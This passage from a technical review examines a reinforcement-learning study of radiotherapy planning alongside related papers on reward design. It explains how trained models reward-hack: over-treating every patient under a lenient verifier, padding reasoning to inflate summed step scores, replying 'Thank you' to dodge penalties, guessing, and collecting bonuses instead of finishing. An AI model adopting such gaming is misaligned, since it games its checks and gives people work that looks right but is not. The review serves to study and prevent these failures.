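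Teshome's other results also make it hard to call reward type secondary. Under the risk-aware verifier, adding the learned PRM lowered concordance from 1.000 to 0.778, a slightly larger drop than the one associated with the lenient verifier. One can still attribute this drop to specification, since a PRM is itself a verifier and this one scored steps badly. That explanation supports a broader claim than Teshome's, that every scorer contributing to the reward needs to be right, including the one for the steps. It does not show that a developer can safely add process rewards once the check on the final plan is sound.

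### A perfect score under the same rules

Outcome and process rewards both reached 1.000 under the risk-aware verifier, but the SFT model already scored 0.970, so neither reward could add more than 0.030. Fifty patients are also too few to reveal rare errors. A model that gave the wrong plan to 5% of patients would still get all 50 right about one time in 13. The keyword reward may have helped or harmed the model in ways this test could not detect.

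The same guideline rules produced the SFT examples, the training reward and the test score. A perfect score therefore shows that the model learned to reproduce the rules. If the rules omit something that matters to a patient, so do the training reward and the test score, and reward hacking that exploits the gap would not show up. Some plans that the verifier marks down may be reasonable. The hospital that gave 80 gray to intermediate-risk patients was following its own protocol, but Teshome's verifier treats 80 gray in 40 sessions as part of a regimen for high-risk patients.

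One of Teshome's tests, a set of 245 cancer-related medical exam questions, did not depend on these rules. The original model answered 58.8% correctly and the trained models between 54.7% and 55.5%. Teshome concludes that training caused no catastrophic forgetting, which seems right. But all the trained models scored lower, and the standard error of about 3.2 percentage points is too large for the test to reliably detect a small loss.

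Scores are quite different when the reference comes from doctors' decisions. In *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026), a team that included both of Teshome's advisers, used the records of 950 colon cancer patients at UCSF. A policy requested information about a patient and then recommended a first treatment, and a language model judged the result against what the patient's oncologist had recorded. Four other oncologists did the same task for 34 test patients and scored 0.573 on average, compared with 0.600 for the best trained model.

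On the choice of treatment alone, the oncologists scored 2.9 out of 5. Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues explain that several treatments can be defensible for the same patient and that doctors often depart from guidelines. The scores also depend on a language model's judgement and a restricted way of questioning the record, so they don't measure how good the oncologists are. But they suggest that a score of 1.000 is possible in Teshome's test because the rules fix in advance which plans count as right, and doctors may disagree about that.

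An evaluation by people who did not write the reward would help. In *An agentic generative large language model for treatment planning of colorectal cancer* (Lyu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), oncologists recorded, for each of 395 patients, the treatments the patient had received and others worth considering. After the model was trained, five oncologists rated plans for 79 test patients without knowing whether a model or a doctor had written them. On a five-point scale for safety, the trained model's plans and the doctors' plans both averaged 4.22, while an untrained Llama model's plans averaged 2.72. Ratings like these could reveal needless treatment even if the training reward ignored it. Teshome lists a clinician audit as future work.

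### Did the plans depend on the reasoning?

A process reward based on reasoning seems most useful if the reasoning influences the plan. Teshome tested this by shuffling the reasoning steps and having each model choose a plan again. The SFT model never changed its plan, and the two GRPO models that had reached 1.000 changed theirs in 2% and 4% of cases. The PPO model changed its plan in 35% of cases, and its score fell from 0.79 to 0.56. Teshome concluded that the best models' reasoning was decorative, while PPO's reasoning affected the plan but led to a worse one.

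A plan may still depend on the reasoning even if shuffling the steps leaves it unchanged, because the model may need the information in the steps but not their order. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, shuffled the lines of reasoning that models had written for competition mathematics and then had the models answer immediately. OLMo-3.1-32B was right 78% of the time whether or not the lines were shuffled, but never when the researchers removed the reasoning. Order mattered more in programming, where shuffling the lines lowered the three models' scores by about 2 to 10 percentage points.

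Deleting single steps can also be misleading. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, found that one model's accuracy on medical questions rose by 76 percentage points when it wrote out its reasoning, but removing any one sentence changed the answer only about 1% of the time. They call this scaffolding, as distinct from decoration, where the reasoning doesn't improve accuracy either.

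A large change after shuffling is more informative. *CRoS* (2026) uses it as a training signal, treating reasoning as more influential if reordering its steps makes the original answer less likely. By that measure, the PPO model's reasoning did affect its plans. To find out whether the other models' reasoning affected theirs, Teshome would have needed to remove the reasoning or change its content, for example by stating the wrong risk group.

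The process reward could still have done harm even if the model had not used its reasoning to choose the plan. The step scores fed into a single reward for the whole rollout, so rewarding a response full of keywords would also have made its plan more likely.

### Ten cancer sites

Teshome then extended the data to 5,267 cases across ten cancer sites, including the lung, breast and bladder. SFT alone reached a concordance of 0.993. Every group was saturated in this experiment because the verifier gave the maximum score to any plan within the accepted ranges.

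To restore differences within the groups, Teshome designed a graded reward that measures how close a plan comes to the reference. Its dose term is e^(−|Δd|/σ), where Δd is the difference from the reference dose and σ controls how quickly the credit falls. If σ were 10 gray, a plan 5 gray off would earn 0.61 for its dose. The dose term penalises an overdose and an underdose of the same size equally, so it does not reflect any difference in the harm they cause. Other terms cover the number of sessions, the type of treatment, chemotherapy and whether the treatment aims to cure.

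The graded score separated weak models from strong ones. The untrained 7B model scored 0.526 and missed the reference dose by 7.8 gray on average, whereas the SFT model scored 0.997, which left little for reinforcement learning to improve. The ten-site experiment therefore confirms that SFT can teach a model these rules, but it does not compare outcome rewards with process rewards or lenient verifiers with risk-aware ones.

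An early run with a single seed had graded scores of only 0.42 for bladder cancer and 0.66 for endometrial cancer, which Teshome took as a sign of systematic over-treatment. The problem disappeared when Teshome retrained the model on the same data with three seeds. Teshome reports the discrepancy and attributes the original result to an under-trained checkpoint, but two later passages in the write-up still describe the over-treatment or call the ten-site study single-seed. The three retrained runs produced identical text, so they offer little more evidence than one run would.

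Teshome argues that the failed replication does not affect the main conclusions because they rest on prostate runs with three seeds. But Teshome does not say that the lenient run had three seeds, and under-training could also explain that run's result. Its concordance of 0.789 lies between the untrained 7B model's 0.664 and the SFT model's 0.970, and its decision overlap of 0.20 is much closer to the untrained model's 0.05 than to the SFT model's 0.99. Without scores for the lenient run's starting checkpoint, we cannot tell how much of the over-treatment came from the reward.

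## Why a trained model gives every case the same strong treatment

If the lenient verifier caused the over-treatment in Teshome's experiment, something else must explain why the errors all went towards stronger treatment. The verifier does not distinguish the high-risk regimen from a suitable plan, so the model earns nothing extra by matching the treatment to the patient. Any other influence in training that favours one of the two plans, even slightly, can then decide which one the model learns. If that influence favours strong treatment, the model may end up giving every patient the strongest regimen.

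### Why a small bonus can decide the treatment

Take a low-risk patient and a group of G rollouts, of which k propose the high-risk regimen and the other G − k propose a suitable plan. Let D be the total reward for the high-risk regimen minus the total reward for the suitable plan, counting both the verifier's score and any reward for the steps. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are

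A_strong = D · (G − k)/G and A_suitable = −D · k/G.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive the same expressions for models that learn to bluff. In any group that contains both plans, the sign of D determines which plan becomes more likely. Standard GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which here is |D| · √(k(G − k))/G, so the size of D cancels out:

A_strong = ±√((G − k)/k), with the same sign as D.

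Suppose a step reward adds 0.05 when a rollout's reasoning discusses intensive therapy at length, and only the rollouts that propose the high-risk regimen do this. Two of the eight rollouts for a low-risk patient propose it.

| Verifier | Plan | Verifier's score | Score plus bonus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Suitable | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.58 |
| Lenient | High-risk regimen | 1.00 | 1.05 | +1.73 |
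| Risk-aware | Suitable | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.58 |
| Risk-aware | High-risk regimen | 0.37 | 0.42 | −1.73 |

Under the lenient verifier, the plans' rewards differ only by the bonus, so GRPO reinforces over-treatment. Under the risk-aware verifier, over-treatment lowers the reward by 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63, which is more than the 0.05 bonus can offset.

The margin is smaller when only part of the plan is too strong. If the hormone therapy alone belongs to the wrong risk group, the loss is 0.63 times the weight of that field. A bonus of 0.05 exceeds this loss when the weight is below about 0.08. Even a risk-aware verifier could therefore permit over-treatment in a field with a low weight.

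In the lenient case, switching these patients from suitable plans to the high-risk regimen raises their proxy reward from 1.00 to 1.05 but lowers their true reward from 1.00 to 0.37, so it is reward hacking in the strict sense. The bonus also rewards this regimen for high-risk patients, for whom it happens to be right. The policy with the highest proxy reward therefore gives every patient the high-risk regimen.

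This explanation is an inference from how GRPO works, not a finding of Teshome's study. Repeating the lenient run with a step bonus for discussing mild treatment could test it. If small bonuses decide the outcome, the model should start to under-treat.

### Ties without a bonus

Even without a bonus, the model's treatment of low-risk patients can change if all their plans earn the same reward. These cases then contribute nothing to the update, but the model uses the same parameters for all patients. If the verifier rejects some mild plans for high-risk patients, training on those patients makes strong plans more likely, and the change can spread to low-risk patients.

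Bottman and Oblomkov saw this kind of spread in a three-billion-parameter model that judged whether Python functions were correct or buggy. When they trained it only on buggy functions, the share of correct functions it recognised fell from 80% to zero by step 30. In another run, which included correct functions, the model still recognised 79% of them at step 100, even though the reward for finding bugs was relatively higher. Low-risk patients with tied rewards would be in much the same position as the correct functions left out of the first run.

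The KL penalty discourages such drift, because Teshome's SFT model already gave mostly correct plans. But making a bonus smaller does not necessarily help the penalty outweigh it, since GRPO's normalisation scales the bonus back up to full strength.

### Extra diagnoses, guesses and higher doses

The reward favours a uniform strategy even more strongly when that strategy sometimes earns extra credit and never loses any. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 959 pathology cases in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*. The model listed up to ten possible diagnoses, requested further tests and then chose a final diagnosis. If a list earns 1 when it contains the right diagnosis and 0 otherwise, adding a name can raise the score but never lower it. Hua and colleagues found that models "systematically append rare diseases to every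 case", which they trace to unusual cases in the training data.

They added a penalty for diagnoses that contradict the facts of the case, such as a disease that the patient's sex rules out. They also replaced the binary reward with one that falls as the list gets longer and as the right diagnosis moves down it. The average list shrank from 9.56 diagnoses to 7.39. The share of lists containing the right diagnosis rose from 62.4% to 64.8%, and the accuracy of the final diagnosis rose from 31.4% to 38.2%. The longer lists had therefore not helped the model find the right answer. However, these figures measure padding across all diagnoses and don't show how much of it was rare diseases.

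The new reward still does little to discourage long lists. With the setting for the first list, a correct diagnosis at the top earns 1.00 if it is alone, 0.78 if one other follows it, and 0.71 if nine others do. The second diagnosis accounts for about three-quarters of the penalty on a list of ten, which may be why the lists still averaged more than seven diagnoses.

Guessing is a similar strategy when a wrong answer costs no more than an admission of ignorance. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared two rewards for answering factual questions. Both gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but one gave −1 for "I don't know" and the other gave 0. These are the results for a Llama model with eight billion parameters that had to answer from memory:

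| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| "I don't know" earns −1 | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| "I don't know" earns 0 | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

The first reward produced the highest accuracy and also the most false answers. An evaluation that counted only right answers would have ranked the model trained with it first.

The choice of training cases can have the same effect as the choice of reward. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on mathematics problems that all had answers, so refusing to answer never earned a reward. The models then refused at most 8% of a separate set of unanswerable problems. When Shi and colleagues replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only a refusal earned a reward, three of the models refused between 79%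 and 85% of the test set, while the smallest refused only 4%. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by at most five percentage points.

In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, the uniform answer offered a certain but smaller reward. The verdict "correct" always earned a reward b and was never checked, while "buggy" earned r only if the model supplied an input on which the function failed. If the model finds such an input with probability p, answering "correct" has the higher expected reward whenever b is greater than p · r. Across tasks in logic, code and arithmetic, no run that started with p · r above b collapsed. In runs that collapsed with p · r well below b, the model gave the honest verdict at most 3% of the time. A much higher reward for finding bugs created the opposite problem. When p · r was three times b, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct functions, down from 80% and 74%.

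The medical case closest to over-treatment comes from intensive care. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, used hospital records to train policies for sepsis drugs, ventilator settings and dialysis. A reward that considers only the patient's condition gives equal credit to two treatments that lead to the same improvement, even if one uses far more of a drug. Xu and colleagues report that policies trained with earlier rewards, which rarely counted the treatment itself, "tend to give higher dosages" than theirs. Their own reward is

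R = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − λC(a),

where Φ scores the patient's condition before (s) and after (s′) a treatment a, γ is a discount factor slightly below one, and C(a) rises with the dose. Over a whole stay, the intermediate values of Φ cancel out, leaving only the patient's first and last condition, while the costs add up. If two courses of treatment lead to the same recovery in the same time, the one with less intervention earns more.

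This penalty is meant to break ties in favour of milder treatment, but it can be too large. In one of their reward functions for sepsis, each hour at the top dose of either drug subtracts 0.25, while Φ runs from 0 to 1. Four hours at the top dose would therefore roughly cancel the reward for taking a patient from the worst possible condition to the best, which could lead to under-treatment.

The cost may not explain the whole difference in doses, because the rewards that Xu and colleagues compared differed in other ways too. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that AI Clinician, an earlier system that learned from patient survival, recommended drugs that raise blood pressure for more patients than doctors did. Doctors gave these drugs to 10.7% of patients in the first two hours after the onset of sepsis and 11.8% in the next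 two, while AI Clinician would have given them to 14.1% and 13.7%.

Estimation errors could also lead to strong doses. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) relays a 2019 criticism of the method behind such systems, which estimates the value of each treatment from past records. Common treatments for the sickest patients have reliably low estimated values because many of those patients die. Rare treatments have noisier estimates, so some look good by chance. A policy that picks the treatment with the highest estimate may then recommend a dangerous one, even if the reward is sound.

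### When doing nothing pays

A model can also learn to withhold treatment from everyone. MedAgentBench tests whether AI agents can carry out clinical routines in a health-record system, such as checking a patient's potassium and ordering a supplement if it is low. In *World Feedback for Clinical Agents*, Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of the benchmark with a program that ended every task immediately, without opening a record. The program passed 41.7% of the tasks because many patients needed no action. When they trained an eight-billion-parameter model on this version with GRPO, its pass rate on cases that required action fell to 0% within 200 steps.

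Mantravadi and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the verifier rewarded inaction only for patients who needed no action, whereas in the over-treatment example it accepts wrong decisions. The model would have received more reward by acting only when necessary, but doing nothing was much easier to learn. If the true reward is the share of correct decisions, it may have risen during training. It fell only if a missed treatment matters more than a needless one, a difference the verifier did not account for.

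The researchers then built version 3, mainly by removing surplus cases that needed no action. Doing nothing passes only 8.9% of its 508 tasks. They also designed the reward to discourage both extremes:

| Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passing the task | +1.00 |
| Partly correct order | +0.10 or +0.25 |
| Needless order | −0.15 |
| Finishing without opening a record | −0.20 |

They note that without the penalty for needless orders, a model would learn to act every time, because any action could earn partial credit.

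Removing the shortcut did not make the routines much easier to learn. The untrained model passed 16.6% of 107 held-out tasks, GRPO raised this to 18.2%, and SFT on worked examples reached 34.1%. The untrained model never succeeded on ten of the 19 task types in the test, so GRPO had little or nothing to reinforce there. Three of the benchmark's 20 task types required exact medical codes that the model could not discover by trial and error. Mantravadi and colleagues did not split the trained models' results into cases that needed action and cases that did not, so it is unclear whether GRPO taught the model to tell them apart.

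A reward can rank every outcome correctly and still produce a policy that treats every case the same way. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to navigate mazes. Reaching the goal earned 1, retreating to an easily reached safe square earned c, and hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0. When c was 0.1, the network almost stopped retreating. At 0.2 it kept reaching the goal in some mazes but soon stopped improving, and at 0.3 or more it retreated every time.

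Retreating has a higher expected reward than trying whenever the chance of success is below c. Early in training, the chance is that low for most mazes, so the policy may give up before it has learned to solve them. Arora and colleagues prove that the update then shrinks in proportion to the probability left for other outcomes, which makes it hard for the policy to recover. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap" in factual questions. With the +1, 0 and −1 rewards that Wei and colleagues used, *TIAR* (2026) calculates that a model should abstain when its chance of being right is below one half. Wei and colleagues' model avoided the trap, perhaps because it was already right in 47% of the answers it attempted.

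Arora and colleagues escaped the trap by changing what training maximises, without changing how the verifier classifies outcomes. Their objective is

(1 − c) log p_success + c log(1 − p_error).

The logarithm makes the first term fall steeply as success becomes rare, so training keeps pushing the model to attempt the task. On competition mathematics problems, the most cautious version gave wrong answers 8.9% of the time, compared with 79.1% for a model rewarded only for success. The cautious version's solve rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower. Uniform behaviour can therefore come from the training method as well as from the verifier specification.

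### How to detect a uniform policy

An average score can hide uniform treatment because the strong plan is right for some patients. The table compares three policies on a hypothetical test set of 70 high-risk and 30 low-risk patients, scored by the risk-aware verifier. The first policy gives everyone the high-risk regimen, the second confuses the two regimens for 30% of patients in each group, and the third gives everyone the low-risk regimen. Signed error is the number of over-treated patients minus the number of under-treated ones, divided by 100.

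| Policy | Average score | High-risk patients | Low-risk patients | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk regimen for all | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.37 | +0.30 |
| 30% mixed up in each group | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | −0.12 |
| Low-risk regimen for all | 0.56 | 0.37 | 1.00 | −0.70 |

The first two policies have the same average score and make the same number of mistakes, but the first over-treats every low-risk patient, while the second over-treats only nine of the 30. Unlike the average score and the absolute error, the signed error shows the direction of the mistakes. It can also mislead, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If a test set contained equal numbers of low- and high-risk patients and a policy gave everyone an intermediate regimen, the signed error would be zero. Scoring each risk group separately would reveal the errors.

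Separate scores are also useful for models that don't treat every case exactly the same way. On version 3 of MedAgentBench, GPT-5.5 passed 78.7% of tasks and GPT-4o passed 74.2%. The gap was much wider on cases that needed no action, where GPT-5.5 passed 93.3% and GPT-4o passed 68.9%.

Comparing a model with a policy that treats every patient the same way shows how much of the model's score requires no judgement about the individual patient. Mantravadi and colleagues subtract 8.9 points, the score for doing nothing, from each model's result. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) compares its trained policy with doctors' decisions, random treatment and no treatment. Detecting over-treatment also requires a comparison with a policy that always gives the strongest treatment. In Teshome's experiment, such a policy could plausibly have matched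 the lenient run's score of 0.789.

Developers can also score constant policies with the training verifier before training begins. In the example above, the lenient verifier would give the high-risk regimen a perfect score for all 100 patients, while the risk-aware verifier would give it 0.81.

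## When adding up step rewards causes the hacking

Even when a verifier scores every step sensibly, the training program can create a harmful reward by adding up the scores. A correct step that does nothing to solve the problem still earns some reward, so the model can increase its total by writing more of these steps. This is the strongest case for blaming process rewards themselves rather than what the verifier checks.

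### Why a sum pays for extra steps

Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with all the reward that arrives from that step onwards. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, write this as

Q(s_t, a_t) = E[Σ_{i≥t} γ^(i−t) r_i],

where r_i is the PRM's score for step i, and the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. They propose using the lowest score instead of the sum:

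G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) for steps up to and including the worst one, and 0 for steps after it.

When γ is 1, an extra step with score x adds x to the sum, which increases the reward whenever x is positive, and the total has no upper limit. If the reward is the minimum step score instead, an extra step either lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a five-step solution has an error in its third step. That step scores −0.5, and the other four score 0.8 each. A padded version adds five harmless restatements of the problem, which score 0.9 each.

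| Solution | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five steps correct | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| Third step wrong | 2.7 | 0.54 | −0.5 |
| Third step wrong, five restatements added | 7.2 | 0.72 | −0.5 |

Correcting the error adds 1.3 to the sum, but padding adds 4.5. Under the minimum, correcting the error still raises the score by 1.3, and padding doesn't raise it at all. Under the average, padding helps, but it would take 14 restatements to overtake the correct solution, and five are not enough.

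The sum also assigns credit oddly within a solution. Before any padding, the five steps of the flawed solution have returns of 2.7, 1.9, 1.1, 1.6 and 0.8, so the wrong third step gets more credit than the correct fifth step, because it comes earlier. Padding raises the wrong step's return to 5.6. With the minimum, the first three steps get −0.5 and the rest get 0, with or without padding.

Cheng and colleagues implement the minimum by transforming the scores and leaving the rest of the training code alone:

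r_i* = r_i · e^(−r_i/T) / Σ_j e^(−r_j/T).

At the paper's setting of T = 0.1, the wrong step in the example keeps nearly all of its −0.5, while the other four scores shrink to almost zero. The code then adds up the transformed scores as before.

### Padding, and planning without solving

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that a model learned padding on its own during training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PPO, adding a PRM's step scores to a reward for correct answers. After one pass through the data, its accuracy on MATH had fallen from 24.9% to 11.2%, while a model trained only on the reward for correct answers reached 30.6%.

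One of the padded responses earned a total of 146.42, although a correct answer was worth only 5. No step could score above 1, so the response must have had more than 140 steps. It began with fragments such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored above 0.9, and ended with an emoji and single words that scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The PRM gave the last steps low scores, but its scale started at zero, so even they added to the total.

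Gao and colleagues first subtracted a threshold from each score and capped the result at zero, so an extra step could never add reward. This brought accuracy back to 30.3%. Combining it with a second remedy, which rewards differences between neighbouring scores, gave 31.4%, less than one percentage point above training on answers alone. They also tried normalising the scores before adding them up, as the process version of GRPO does, but this only delayed the drop in accuracy. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five.

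Cheng and colleagues compared summing the step rewards with taking their minimum. They trained a PRM on Lightman and colleagues' human step labels, then used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 competition problems. Training collapsed at step 25 with the sum, and by step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, training was stable for more than 200 steps, and the best checkpoint averaged 49.3%. Training on final answers alone gave 48.3% and took about three times as many steps as the minimum to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems.

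The same PRM supplied the scores in both runs, so its errors alone cannot explain the difference. The collapsed models learned to plan at length and never solve the problem, rather than to pad their answers. Cheng and colleagues print one training example in which three planning steps scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, and four of the six solution steps that followed scored below zero. All nine scores add up to 2.54, but the planning steps alone add up to 2.71, so the model would have received a higher total reward by stopping after the plan.

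Using the minimum gives an even stronger incentive to stop after the plan, since the minimum rises from −0.70 for the whole response to 0.75 for the plan alone. But on the response the model actually wrote, the minimum worked better because it made all nine steps less likely, with the largest reduction at the first wrong step, whereas the sum made the planning steps more likely and the solution steps less likely.

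That protection was temporary, because in every run that used only the PRM, the model eventually found responses with no errors to penalize, such as "Thank you" or an empty reply. In the main run this happened at step 270, when the process reward climbed and answer correctness dropped sharply. Using the minimum step reward stops a model from hiding an error among good steps, but the model can still avoid errors by not attempting the problem. Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the best average to 53.3%, although nearly all of that gain came from one small benchmark, AMC23.

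### Hacking without a sum

In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on multiple-choice medical questions without using the correct answers. A medical PRM scored each step, and the reward for a response was either the minimum of its step scores or their average, which Teshome also used for the learned PRM in *RadOncReason*. With the minimum, accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points and the reward levelled off at about 0.74. With the average, the reward approached 1.0, but accuracy ended 0.9 points below the untrained model's.

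Fan and colleagues attribute this to dilution, as in the padded example. Diluting serious errors enough to bring the average close to 1 would take a lot of padding, so the model may also have learned to write bland steps that the PRM seldom faults. Fan and colleagues had anticipated the empty-reply problem and gave zero reward to any response without a readable answer.

Averages can also push a model towards fewer steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models put the whole solution into one step when the reward was the fraction of steps that were correct. A single step judged correct scores 1/1, while one error in a five-step solution lowers the score to 4/5. When the average step score made up 40% of the reward, models instead split simple operations into many small steps.

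Multiplying the scores cannot reward length, because multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 never makes a product larger. Agrawal and colleagues nevertheless found hacking when they trained on the product of a PRM's step scores. The PRM reward rose rapidly while the correctness of the answers stayed nearly flat. They then had a second PRM, which had played no part in training, score the same responses to hard problems:

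| Training reward | Training PRM | Second PRM | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

The product-trained model had learned to write answers that one PRM scored highly but the other did not. Wrong answers with high PRM scores tended to have more words and steps than those with low scores. Since multiplying step scores cannot reward length, the PRM itself must have given higher scores to something that accompanied length, perhaps the repeated stock phrases that Agrawal and colleagues found in these answers.

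VeriGate, the paper's own method, does add up the scores of later steps, but only when every rollout in a group has failed, and it compares each total with the average for that prompt. In the main experiment, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, VeriGate reached 41.6% on a set of MATH problems, compared with 39.8% for outcome rewards and 14.2% for the product of step scores. Without the restriction to failed groups, and using only the PRM, summed scores still reached 34.0%, so adding up scores does not always lead to collapse. The product's low result shows that hacking can also happen without a sum.

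An experiment on video editing separates the two even more clearly. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained an agent to make film trailers. One language model judged each turn, and another helped judge the result. They normalised each turn's score against the scores of other rollouts at the same turn, then added half of the normalised score to the outcome advantage. They did not add up the scores of later turns.

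| Training | Tool calls per task | Cut off before finishing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 52.2 | 0.3% | 0.413 |
| Turn scores at a fixed weight | 165.8 | 44.1% | 0.334 |
| Turn scores faded out | 99.5 | 6.2% | 0.447 |

When the process reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent kept gathering evidence and often ran out of budget before delivering anything. The normalisation removes any automatic bonus for an extra turn, so a plausible cause is that the judge rewarded inspection and reflection even when it was time to finish. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented most of the damage. On the longest type of task, the fixed weight still scored higher than outcome rewards, at 0.239 against 0.201.

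### A controller that kept running tests

Two students in the Stanford course for which Teshome wrote *RadOncReason* compared three rewards in the same code-repair environment. They trained a controller, a network of about 7,000 parameters, to choose among eight actions, such as editing the program, writing a test, running the tests or stopping. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a language model used without further training, wrote the edits and tests. The controller could take at most 20 actions per program and received +1 if it stopped when all the available tests were passing.

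| Reward | Held-out problems solved | Actions per program | Running tests | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 73.6% | 6.4 | 9% | 15% |
| Final result minus a charge for resources | 78.2% | 5.2 | 8% | 19% |
| Final result plus eight step terms | 0.0% | 14.5 | 31% | 4% |

The last two columns give each action's share of all actions late in training. With the step terms, all five random seeds ended at zero. Four of them had solved 80% to 90% of a smaller test set early in training, so the controller could do the task before training on the step terms led it to stop.

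The students concluded that it was collecting bonuses. Their reward table makes it possible to check whether bonuses could be worth more than the +1 for finishing:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| First test run after an edit | +0.02 |
| Each test that stops failing | +0.05 |
| New valid test | +0.05 |
| New test that exposes an existing bug | +0.10 |
| Redundant test | −0.02 |
| Repeated action | −0.02 |
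| Syntax error | −0.05 |
| Stopping without testing | −0.05 |

Alternating between editing and testing for all 20 actions earns only 10 × 0.02 = 0.20 from test runs. Writing 20 valid tests earns 1.00, minus 0.38 for repeating the action, which leaves 0.62. If each new test also exposes a bug, the total is 20 × 0.15 − 0.38 = 2.62, and eight such tests in a row are enough to exceed the reward of 1 for finishing. The bonus for exposing a bug is available only while the program is still broken. An agent can also fix the same tests repeatedly. An edit that repairs ten tests earns 0.50, and nothing is subtracted if a later edit breaks them again, so repairing the same ten tests twice earns as much as finishing.

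Bonuses can therefore add up to more than +1, but the controller keeps them when it finishes. The highest total would come from collecting bonuses, repairing the program and stopping just before the limit. A controller that never stops misses the extra +1, and running tests, which it did far more often than before, was one of the lowest-reward actions available. The collapse looks more like a failure to learn when to stop, after the bonuses had removed most of the incentive to finish quickly, than like the best policy for this reward.

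The 0.0% may also overstate the loss of skill. The controller sampled its actions during training but ran deterministically in the final evaluation. If it always took the most probable action, it might never take one with a 4% share, and would then leave a repaired program unsubmitted.

The students had already limited the first bonus to one test run per edit, and the collapse happened anyway. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes, and that even a one-time bonus can change which course of action scores best. As in Teshome's process runs, the step terms also added new checks, so the position of the reward may not have caused the collapse.

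### Step rewards that cancel out

A similar problem appeared in 1998, when researchers rewarded an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle for making progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which step rewards avoid this. They assign each state s a potential Φ(s), an estimate of how promising it is, and reward the change:

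F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

As in Xu and colleagues' reward for intensive care, the intermediate potentials cancel. With T steps and γ equal to 1:

[Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

If every final state has potential zero, the total is −Φ(s_0). This depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not choose, so it is the same for every course of action and the best policy does not change. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that this holds however inaccurate the potential is. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of step reward can change the best policy in some environment.

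In the code-repair task, the potential could be −0.05 times the number of failing tests. Fixing ten tests would then earn 0.50, and breaking them would lose 0.50. A controller that starts with ten failing tests collects a total of 0.50 from these changes in potential, whatever it does. If it stops without fixing anything, it receives the 0.50 at the end, when the potential rises to zero. Only the +1 for a working program separates good episodes from bad ones. Individual steps around a loop may still earn something, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

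These rewards can still speed up learning, because they change the credit for each step. With γ equal to 1, the return from step t becomes the outcome reward minus Φ(s_t), so a success counts for more when it started from an unpromising position. The benefit disappears if the program sums the rewards and gives GRPO one number per response. The shaping rewards then have the same total for every response in the group, so subtracting the group's average removes them. *TACO* (2026) rewards a tool call for improving the model's chance of a right answer. It treats the theorem as support for its design and not as a guarantee, partly because GRPO's normalisation departs from the theorem's assumptions.

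*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to arbitrary PRM scores. The simpler of its two methods subtracts a response's average step score from each step's score, so the step rewards always add up to zero. The other lowers the step rewards of wrong answers and raises those of right answers just enough to keep every right answer ahead of the wrong ones.

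They tested these methods on about 84,000 existing responses to 5,750 questions, with each step labelled +1 or −1. When they simply added the step labels to the reward for a correct answer, about 30% of the top-scoring responses were wrong. With either of their methods, none were. With the differences that Gao and colleagues had used, about 21% were still wrong, probably because those differences add up to the score of the first step. The model writes that step, so its score varies between responses, whereas the potential of the prompt is the same for every response to it.

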